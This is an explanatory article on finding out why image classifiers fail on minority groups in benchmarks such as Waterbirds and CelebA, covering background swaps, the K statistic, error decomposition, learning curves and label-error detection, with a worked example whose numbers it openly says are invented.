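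Conversely, grey may not be neutral for a network that trained only on scenery and has never seen a plain grey background. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a similar problem with pictures that stack a handwritten 0 or 1 above a second image. If the digit is blacked out, the network may treat the empty space as evidence for a 1, because a 1 contains fewer white pixels. Grey could likewise resemble an overcast sky over the sea and be treated as evidence for a waterbird. It can't have favoured one class by much here, because the worst-group figures on grey, each the lower of the waterbird and landbird scores, are all near 94%. Testing on several blank backgrounds is one way to check. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tests objects on black, on white and on random noise whose mix of coarse and fine detail resembles that of natural images.

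### Changing gender without changing hair

In Waterbirds, the bird and the background occupy different pixels, and CUB provides the outlines that separate them. Face images have no comparable outline separating the spurious cue from the attribute being classified. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues point out that spurious features can lie on the object itself, as with facial attributes, so discarding the background doesn't help.

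A paired swap for CelebA would show the same hair on a man and on a woman. But an image editor that turns a blond woman into a man tends to shorten the hair, which leaves less of the color visible. If the classifier then switches to "not blond", the cause could be the face, the hair length or the smaller area of hair. The editor may also darken the hair, since most men in its training photographs have darker hair.

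It is easier to keep the face and change the hair. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, did this to produce training images of blond men and non-blond women. One program located the hair, and an image generator repainted it in the other colour. They retrained the classifier on these images and report better worst-group accuracy than existing methods. The improvement is consistent with gender having misled the classifier, but the new images also increased the number and variety of blond men, which may have helped too.

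Their images wouldn't work as a test because of how they filtered them. The program sometimes missed the hair, and the generator sometimes failed to change it, so they discarded any edited image to which the ordinary classifier still gave a high probability for the old class. Suppose the edit gives a man bright blond hair, but the classifier still predicts "not blond" because he is a man. The filter would discard the image as a failed edit, although a test of reliance on gender needs to count such cases.

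A researcher could change dark hair to the same blond in photographs of men and women, and compare how often the model's answer switches to "blond". For the test to be fair, people would need to check the edits without seeing the model's answers. The photographs of men and women would also need to match in hair length and visible hair area. Otherwise, a lower rate for men could mean that short hair is harder to judge.

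*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) describes a method that needs no outline of the cue. It alters an image until a classifier's prediction changes, then runs a second classifier, trained to recognise the cue, on the altered image. On Waterbirds, the land and water classifiers responded less to images altered for a Group DRO model than to those altered for an ordinary model. Results for faces would be harder to interpret because a gender classifier may use hair, so it could respond to a change of hair color even if the blond-hair classifier ignored gender.

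### Training on swapped backgrounds

Roder and Schweighofer describe an experiment that changes the cue in training. A small network, trained on 287 hand-marked pictures, separates each bird from its background. An image generator fills the hole this leaves, and the method pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds throughout the classifier's training. The classifier sees the same birds with the same labels, but the background no longer predicts the class.

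| Network and training | With minority groups | Without minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| ResNet-50, swapped backgrounds | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| Vision transformer, ordinary | 63.1% | 21.4% |
| Vision transformer, swapped backgrounds | 90.8% | 89.8% |

The last column shows the strongest result. When the training set had no minority images, swapping raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy by nearly 59 points without adding any new photographs of birds. The model's failure without swapping therefore can't have come from poor photographs or too few birds.

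The method also resizes, shifts and rotates the birds, and this added variety may explain some of the gain but is unlikely to be the main reason. When Roder and Schweighofer applied stronger general-purpose distortions to whole pictures instead, worst-group accuracy without minority groups fell to 15.9%. The quality of the edited backgrounds mattered little, since filling the hole with the average colour of the scene lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. The transformer results are less certain because Roder and Schweighofer didn't retune the settings for that network.

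CLIP, Qwen3-VL and SAM 3 were all tested without having trained on Waterbirds. SAM 3, which marks the region matching a text description, scored 38.0% on its worst group. Qwen3-VL was asked whether the picture showed a landbird or a waterbird species and told, "Ignore the background for your answer." Its performance dropped significantly without such a prompt. Since the instruction mentions only the background, the model was probably using the background when it wasn't told to ignore it.

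The prompted model still got 29.4% of its worst group wrong, and the reason is less clear. Its accuracy on the whole test set was 86.5%, or about 782 mistakes. If the worst group was landbirds on water, about 663 of those mistakes were in that group, and the model was right on about 97% of all other images. This would be strong evidence that the model relied on the background. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, accuracy on the other images was only about 88%, and misinterpretation of the word "waterbird" could explain more of the errors. The scores for all four groups would show which case applies, and a paired swap would then show how many answers depend on the background.

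A comparison with another benchmark suggests that class names affect CLIP's worst-group accuracy. On Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in different landscapes, that accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 92.4%, against 31.5% on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this to the many dog pictures in the training data of models like CLIP and to the weak link between breeds and landscapes. Another possible reason is that "corgi" has a much clearer meaning than "waterbird".

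### K and its sanity checks

Paired swaps need images that someone can edit. Bell and colleagues proposed K as a statistic that needs only group labels and two trained models:

K = log [ P(worst group's true labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's true labels | ordinary model) ].

The reweighted model is trained with each image weighted by N divided by the size of its group, where N is the size of the training set, so a waterbird on land has a weight of 86 and a landbird on land a weight of 1.4. If the ordinary model gives a blond man a 10% probability of being blond and the reweighted model gives him 80%, that image contributes log 8, or about 2.1. The published values are about this size, so they are presumably averages per image. If the logarithm is natural, CelebA's K of 2.39 means the true label is typically about 11 times as probable under the reweighted model as under the ordinary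 model.

The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across groups with ordinary training.

| Benchmark | Class and second attribute | K | Spread between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond hair, gender | 2.39 | 23.61 |
| Waterbirds | bird type, land or water | 1.32 | 12.65 |
| Citybirds | bird type, city or countryside | 1.32 | 15.57 |
| Animals vs. Plants | animal or plant, Asia or Europe | 0.22 | 6.47 |
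| ImageNet-9 photographs | nine objects, no attribute recorded | −0.01 | 0.65 |
| MultiNLI | relation between two sentences, negation words | −0.15 | 10.81 |
| NICO++ | 60 objects, six contexts | −0.47 | 11.14 |

Bell and colleagues checked K by altering the benchmarks. K rose on both Waterbirds and CelebA as they strengthened the link between class and attribute. On Waterbirds, K fell as they added noise to the backgrounds, which made the cue harder to use. Noise didn't lower K when the background carried no information about the class. A network might memorise noise, so they also tried solid grey backgrounds and got the same result as with pure noise.

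Adding noise to the birds had the opposite effect and raised K, because the ordinary model depended more on the background when the bird was harder to see. K therefore doesn't measure the cue alone. Two datasets with the same backgrounds and the same 95% match would get different values of K if one had blurrier birds.

Animals vs. Plants is a control for group size. Each group has exactly as many images as its counterpart in Waterbirds, including a smallest training group of 56. But a simple classifier trained on a pretrained network's features couldn't tell Asia from Europe better than chance, so the region was of little use as a cue. K was 0.22, compared with 1.32 for Waterbirds, so group sizes explain little of the Waterbirds value. However, the control doesn't cover rare groups that look different from the rest of their class. A plant photographed in Asia looks much like one photographed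 in Europe, whereas blond men may not look much like blond women.

### Gaps without a sign of the cue

NICO++ and MultiNLI both have large gaps between groups but a negative K. MultiNLI's spread of 10.81 points is close to the 12.65 for Waterbirds. A negative K means that the reweighted model gave the worst group's true labels a lower probability than the ordinary model did. If a spurious cue were the main cause of the gaps in NICO++ and MultiNLI, reweighting should have helped.

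The evidence is weaker for MultiNLI than for NICO++. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, so Bell and colleagues used the language model BERT, and they warn that BERT's K can't be compared with values from an image network. Other results also suggest that rebalancing helps on MultiNLI. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, Group DRO scored 77.7% on the worst group, against 65.9% for ordinary training. A reweighted model can get more answers right and still have a lower K if it is very confident in its remaining mistakes.

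The tiny groups in NICO++ could also explain its negative K. A model trained with enormous weight on a handful of pictures may memorise them and do no better on new ones, whether or not it relies on the context. So the negative K shows that reweighting failed, which makes the cue a less likely cause of the gap but doesn't rule it out.

The opposite error is also possible. On the ImageNet-9 photographs, K is about zero and the groups score almost equally, but Xiao and colleagues measured a 14.3-point effect of the background on a ResNet-50. This version of the benchmark has no background labels, so its groups are just the nine classes, and each class usually appears on a background that suits it. Relying on the background rarely causes errors on such images, so neither the group scores nor K can detect that reliance.

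### Why a high K doesn't prove reliance

Reweighting also helps when a group is merely rare. Kirichenko and colleagues mention earlier work that retrained the last layer on class-balanced data for problems where some classes have few examples. K doesn't distinguish this benefit from that of ignoring a cue.

The odds calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let E be the odds in favour of the true label from the object alone, and let b be the factor by which the training proportions count against that label. An ordinary model that has learned those proportions exactly gives the label a probability of E/(b + E). A reweighted model gives it E/(1 + E). The contribution to K is therefore

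log [ (b + E) / (1 + E) ].

A blond man's hair might favour "blond" by 3 to 1. If the ordinary model ignores gender, b is 5.7, which reflects only the scarcity of blond hair, and the contribution is log(8.7/4), or 0.78. If the model also uses gender, b is 48 and the contribution is log(51/4), or 2.5. The contribution can therefore be well above zero even when the model doesn't use gender.

The contribution is largest when the object gives almost no evidence for its label, and it can never exceed log b. For a model that ignores the cue, the limit is log 5.7 = 1.74 on CelebA and log 3.3 = 1.19 on Waterbirds. The measured values of K, 2.39 and 1.32, exceed these limits. On CelebA the excess is large enough to suggest that the classifier uses gender or something that goes with it, such as hair length. On Waterbirds the excess is small, and the better evidence of reliance on the cue is the comparison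 with Animals vs. Plants, which has the same class imbalance but a K of only 0.22. The limits are not strict for real networks, which are often overconfident in their mistakes. For example, a model that gives a blond man a 0.1% chance of being blond can push K above the limit without using gender.

K would be more informative if the ordinary model in its denominator were replaced by one that gives the two classes equal weight but ignores the second attribute. The scarcity of blond hair would then affect both models equally and largely cancel out. A high K could still mean either that the classifier used gender or that blond men were hard to learn from the few examples available.

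## Splitting a group's error into its causes

A paired swap tests for one cause of error, but a group's error rate usually has several, and each needs a different remedy. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) proposed splitting the error rate into three parts. They wanted developers to find out why a model predicts less accurately for one gender or ethnic group before trying to correct it.

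### Noise, bias and variance

Imagine training the same kind of network 100 times, each time on a new random sample of images. For any test image, the *main prediction* is the answer that most of the networks give. The *optimal prediction* is the answer that would match the label most often, given everything visible in the image. Chen and colleagues use these to define three quantities:

- *Noise* is the probability that the label differs from the optimal prediction.
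- *Bias* is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal prediction, and 0 otherwise.
- *Variance* is the share of networks whose answer differs from the main prediction.

The expected error rate on the image is

error = (2q − 1) × noise + bias ± variance,

where q is the share of networks that give the optimal prediction. The variance is added if the main prediction is optimal and subtracted if it isn't. Averaging over a group's images gives the group's error rate.

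If 30 of the 100 networks classify a clear, correctly labelled image of a gull as a landbird, the bias is 0, the variance is 0.3 and the error rate is 30%. If 70 do, the bias is 1. The variance is still 0.3, but the networks that disagree with the majority are now right, so the error rate is 1 − 0.3, or 70%.

More training images reduce variance. A different model or training method can reduce bias. Noise falls only if the developer gets better information, such as more careful labels or, for CelebA, the uncropped photographs. If two groups differ in noise, then without extra information a model can have equal error rates on both only by doing worse than the best possible classifier on at least one of them.

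The split has no separate term for errors caused by reliance on a spurious cue. Most of them will count as bias, since a network learns the same link between water and waterbirds from nearly every sample of Waterbirds images. But whether an error counts as bias depends on the group proportions used to define the optimal prediction. For a blurred tern on land whose appearance favours "waterbird" by 20 to 1, the optimal prediction under the training proportions is still "landbird", so the network's error counts as noise. If all four groups were equally common, the optimal prediction would be "waterbird", and the same error would count as bias.

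Wrong labels don't always count as noise either. If the dataset labels every meadowlark "waterbird", "waterbird" is the optimal prediction for a meadowlark, and the noise is zero. A network that correctly predicts "landbird" then adds to the bias. Chen and colleagues exclude such systematic errors from the scope of their method.

Developers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data. Noise and bias are harder to estimate because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes, the best possible classifier is usually unknown. Chen and colleagues tried several approximations on census data used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One method estimated the noise for men at 10% to 19%, and another at 0.1% to 4%. Both methods gave a lower upper limit for women than for men, but their ranges for men don't overlap.

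*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) defines noise in image classification as the error that comes from disagreement over an image's label. Researchers can measure this noise directly by having several people relabel the images, at least for a few hundred images.

### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how the error rate changes with the number of training images. Chen and colleagues train a model on subsets of different sizes, measure each group's error on held-out data, and fit

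error = α × n^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training examples from the group. The first term shrinks as n grows, and more data can remove it. The floor δ is what would remain with unlimited data, namely the noise and whatever bias the model still has.

On the census data, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model missed shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Based on the fitted curves, the gap would still be about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. In a set of book reviews, only 18% were of books by women, and the model predicted their ratings less accurately. The error floors for male and female authors were almost the same (0.0011 and 0.0013), so the gap probably came from having too few reviews of books by women. Training on more patients seemed unlikely to improve predictions of death among cancer patients in intensive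 care, and Chen and colleagues recommended collecting more information about each patient, such as laboratory results.

A group's error also depends on the images from other groups, since a network can learn what a gull looks like from gulls on water. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore include both the group's own count, n_g, and the total, n:

error = σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ.

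Suppose a developer doubles the waterbirds on land in the training set from 56 to 112. If p is one half, the first term falls by 29%, while the second hardly changes because the total rises only from 4,795 to 4,851. The extra images also cut the share of waterbirds shown on water from 95% to 90%, which weakens the background as a cue. The formula has no term for this correlation between bird and background, so a developer who fitted the curve would attribute the effect of the weaker cue to the larger number of images. Fitting the curve to training sets with the same group proportions avoids this.

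The floor, δ, is the least reliable part of the fit. Chen and colleagues warn that it is hard to estimate because the first term usually dominates at practical sample sizes. The assumed shape of the curve can also be wrong. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) found that about 14% of learning curves either got worse with more data at some point or did not show steadily diminishing returns. The share was 27.9% for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. The data were tables of numbers and categories, so the rate for image networks may be different.

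### Telling rare images from mislabelled ones

A learning curve describes a whole group, but correcting labels requires knowing which images to check. Gulls in forests and mislabelled sparrows both have a high loss, so loss alone doesn't show which labels are wrong. Some methods therefore track how the network's prediction for an image changes with further training.

D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, use *data augmentation*, which here means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of an image. They reason that extra views help a network learn a rare but correctly labelled image but don't make a wrong label easier to predict. They augment every image for the first three passes through the data. From the fourth pass on, they rank the images by the probability the network gives to the recorded label and augment only the lowest 20%.

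To test this, D'souza and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 so that 20% of the images had randomly shuffled labels and another 20% were atypical. In one version, the atypical images appeared once and the typical ones twice. In the other, the atypical images were those with the lowest consistency scores. Without augmentation, the mislabelled and atypical images had similarly low probabilities, and by the end of training the two were indistinguishable. Targeted augmentation kept them apart throughout. On the version of CIFAR-10 with duplicated images, it also raised test accuracy from 60.7% to 83.1%, but on CIFAR-100 augmenting every image worked better (54.3% against 48.8%). Plots of the rankings show the separation, but the researchers don't report how many images a cut-off would sort correctly.

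Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, use the order in which a network forgets images:

1. Split the training set into two halves and train a network on the first half until it classifies every image in it correctly.
2. Continue training the same network on the second half only.
3. For each image in the first half, record the pass after which the network never classifies it correctly again.

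The network quickly forgets mislabelled images, because the second half contains many similar images with the right label. It forgets rare images slowly, because the second half contains few images like them.

Maini and colleagues gave 10% of the images a wrong label and measured how well several scores identified them. The table gives each score's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Imagenette is a collection of ten ImageNet classes.

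| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the network learns the image for good | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.834 |
| Share of first-half training spent classifying it correctly | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.912 |
| Average confidence in its label during first-half training | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.786 |
| When the network forgets it | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.931 |
| Learning and forgetting combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.957 |

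Forgetting time isn't always the best single score, but its main advantage is that it seldom flags rare images as mislabelled. In an experiment where some kinds of object had 500 images and others as few as 32, learning time depended strongly on how rare the kind of object was, but forgetting time hardly did. Removing the images that the network learned last also hurt test accuracy more than removing random images.

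Neither method is likely to work as well on Waterbirds. The theory behind forgetting assumes that a rare image has almost nothing in common with the rest of the data, but a gull in a forest shares its background with thousands of landbirds. Training on the second half would therefore push the network towards calling the gull a landbird, just as it would for a mislabelled sparrow. Maini and colleagues saw this when they trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes. Horses against blue backgrounds and planes against green ones were among the images it forgot first. Flipping and cropping the gull doesn't help much, because most of the copies still show a forest.

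*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) offers a partial remedy, which is to calibrate the model so that predictions it makes with 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. In datasets with rare classes, uncalibrated detectors tended to rate examples from those classes as suspect, while calibrated detectors did not. But a model can be calibrated on average and still give waterbirds on land too low a probability of being waterbirds, so a minority group defined by a cue would probably need its own calibration.

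### Relabelling by people and by models

The most reliable way to find a wrong label is to look at the image again. Votes from several people can help distinguish errors from ambiguity. If 48 of 50 people reject a label, it is probably wrong, but if 27 reject it and 23 accept it, the image is ambiguous. For the CIFAR-10 test set, researchers collected about 50 votes per image, and the most common vote differed from the recorded label for 0.8% of images.

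A majority vote reduces random mistakes but not those that most annotators share, as Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. In their study, seven trained annotators relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, and had to revise their guidelines repeatedly as new cases came up. Even careful relabelling doesn't settle every case. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the new labels with an earlier relabelling of the same images, and the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images.

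Guo also examined the ImageNet validation images that 66 different classifiers all misclassified, and found that 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all validation images. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. However, these 1,892 images contain only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. On Waterbirds, selecting the images that every classifier gets wrong would also collect gulls in forests, since all the networks would have learned the same background cue.

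Strong current models can do some of the relabelling. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected the label. Precision is the share of rejected labels that were really wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that the models rejected.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet images | 0.68 | 0.47 |
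| Images that several classifiers misclassified | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet-A, checked by one person | – | 0.07 |

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an older network misclassified, from which people then picked the clear ones. One annotator found wrong labels on about 10% of the images that could be decided, and the two models together caught only one of these errors. On test images with known answers, the annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels but never rejected a correct one.

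Two models can agree on a wrong answer. Volkov and colleagues selected the ImageNet images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, a model trained on images and text, gave the same answer. They had chosen these two models because the models' errors were mostly unrelated, but the shared answer still contradicted the new labels for 4.7% of the selected images.

Shared errors would be a bigger problem with Waterbirds, because a judge might rely on the background too, as Qwen3-VL seems to. Such a judge would often agree with the classifier that a gull in a forest was a landbird and report a label error, so the split would attribute mistakes caused by the background to the labels. Showing the judge only the cut-out bird on a grey background would remove most of this risk.

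To measure why a classifier fails, it is safer to have people label the images before they see any predictions. Volkov and colleagues warn that showing annotators a model's answers may nudge them towards the same labels. People and models still seem to do best together. In a case study on difficult images, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that annotators accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time.

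### Finding failing subsets without group labels

All of this assumes the developer already knows which group is failing. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for finding such groups when nobody has labelled them. The method uses a model such as CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists. It then looks for clusters of images that share a label and a wrong prediction. Finally, it compares each cluster with thousands of phrases and picks the phrase that best describes it.

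To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, with three kinds of failing subset:

- **Rare:** a subclass made up only 1% to 10% of its class.
- **Correlated:** the class went with another attribute, with a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8.
- **Noisily labelled:** 1% to 30% of the labels in one subclass were wrong.

Domino found the failing subset in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the subset's name or a synonym for 34.7% of rare subsets, 41.0% of correlated subsets and 39.0% of noisily labelled subsets.

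These three kinds describe how the researchers built the test cases. Domino doesn't report which kind it has found, so a developer who finds a cluster of "men with blond hair" still has to work out why the model fails on them. On correlated subsets, the classifier's internal representation was nearly as useful as CLIP's for finding the cluster, while on the others it was much worse. This difference might help identify the cause. A classifier that relies on an attribute has to represent it, so a subset that is easy to find from the classifier's features is more likely to involve a spurious cue. Eyuboglu and colleagues did not test this as a way of telling the causes apart.

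### A procedure, with invented numbers

No single method separates all the causes, but a developer can combine several in a fixed order:

1. Calculate a confidence interval for the group's score, to rule out a gap that is due to chance.
2. Have people relabel the group's images without seeing the recorded labels or the model's answers.
3. Run a paired swap on the images whose labels are correct.
4. Plot a learning curve for the errors that depend on the background.

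The counts in the rest of this section are invented. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 180 of the 642 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set, an error rate of 28.0%. The 95% confidence interval is about 25% to 32%, so if the error rate on the other groups is around 5%, chance can't explain the gap.

Annotators then look at each bird on a grey background. They find that 30 of the 180 images show landbirds, so the model was right and the label was wrong. Two models with Guo's precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.68 would find only about 20 of these 30 and would also reject about 3 correct labels. The annotators should also check the 462 images the model got "right", because it may have learned to repeat the dataset's mistakes.

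The developer pastes the other 150 birds onto water. The model still gets 30 of them wrong, perhaps because they are blurred or belong to a species it has rarely seen. It recognises the remaining 120 on water but not on land.

| Result | Images | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, model right | 30 | 4.7 points |
| Right label, model wrong on both backgrounds | 30 | 4.7 points |
| Right label, model wrong only on land | 120 | 18.7 points |
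| All errors | 180 | 28.0 points |

The background therefore accounts for 18.7 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The swap also needs a control in which one scene is replaced with another of the same type.

The developer trains new networks on a random quarter and a random half of each group to estimate how much of the 18.7 points would disappear with more data. These subsets have 14 and 28 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the full set. Suppose the share of birds misclassified only on land is 25.4% with 14 images, 21.5% with 28 and 18.7% with 56. The curve 12 + 50.1 × n^(−0.5) fits all three results. It predicts 16.7% with 112 images and approaches 12% as the number of images grows.

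The prediction for 112 images is fairly robust to small changes in the results, but the floor isn't. If the middle result had been 21.0% instead of 21.5%, the fitted floor would be about 16% and the prediction 17.5%. If it had been 22.0%, the floor would be about −90%, which is impossible, and the prediction 15.5%. Each result has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a developer can use a curve like this to estimate the effect of doubling the data, but not the effect of unlimited data.

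The curve keeps the proportions constant, so it shows the effect of adding images of every kind. The developer can also add only waterbirds on land. Suppose that doubling them to 112, with everything else unchanged, cuts the share misclassified only on land from 18.7% to 13.0%. Based on the curve, about 2 points of that 5.7-point drop would come from having more data, and the rest from weakening the correlation.

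### When causes overlap

The developer's table attributes 18.7 points of the error to the background, but adding more minority images would also remove 5.7 of those points, because some errors have two causes and fixing either one is enough. If the developer had added the images before running the swap, the table would have attributed only 13.0 points to the background.

The same problem affects the labels. Suppose the model answers "waterbird" for 20 of the 30 mislabelled landbirds when they appear on water. Swapping the backgrounds before correcting the labels would count these 20 as errors caused by the background, since the new answers match the wrong labels. The background would then account for 140 images, or 21.8 points, and the labels for only 10.

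The next table shows how many points of the group's error each cause accounts for if the developer fixes it before or after the others. It assumes that the extra images don't help the classifier with the 30 hard birds or change its answers for the mislabelled ones.

| Cause | Fixed first | Fixed last |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 21.8 | 13.0 |
| Wrong labels | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Too few waterbirds on land (56 instead of 112) | 5.7 | 0 |

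Including the 4.7 points for hard birds, the first column adds up to 36.9 points, more than the total error of 28.0, because it counts the overlaps more than once. The second column adds up to only 19.3 because it leaves the overlaps out. Averaging over every possible order would make the parts add up to the total but hide how much they overlap.

In the formula by Chen and colleagues, too, the effect of a wrong label depends on how often the networks are right. The label contributes (2q − 1) × noise to the error, where q is the share of networks that classify the image correctly. If all 100 networks recognise a sparrow labelled "waterbird", correcting the label lowers the error rate on that image from 100% to 0%. If only 30 do, correcting it raises the error rate from 30% to 70%. Chen and colleagues write that the noise cancels out when comparing two models, but by their formula this is true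 only for squared errors, not for counts of right and wrong answers.

Correcting the labels first makes sense because until then nobody knows which answers are mistakes. The order of the other two causes, the background and the number of images, is more arbitrary, so the developer should report both columns. Here, the background accounts for at least 13.0 points in any order, the labels for at most 4.7, and the shortage of images for at most 5.7. A developer who could fix only one of the three should therefore choose the background.
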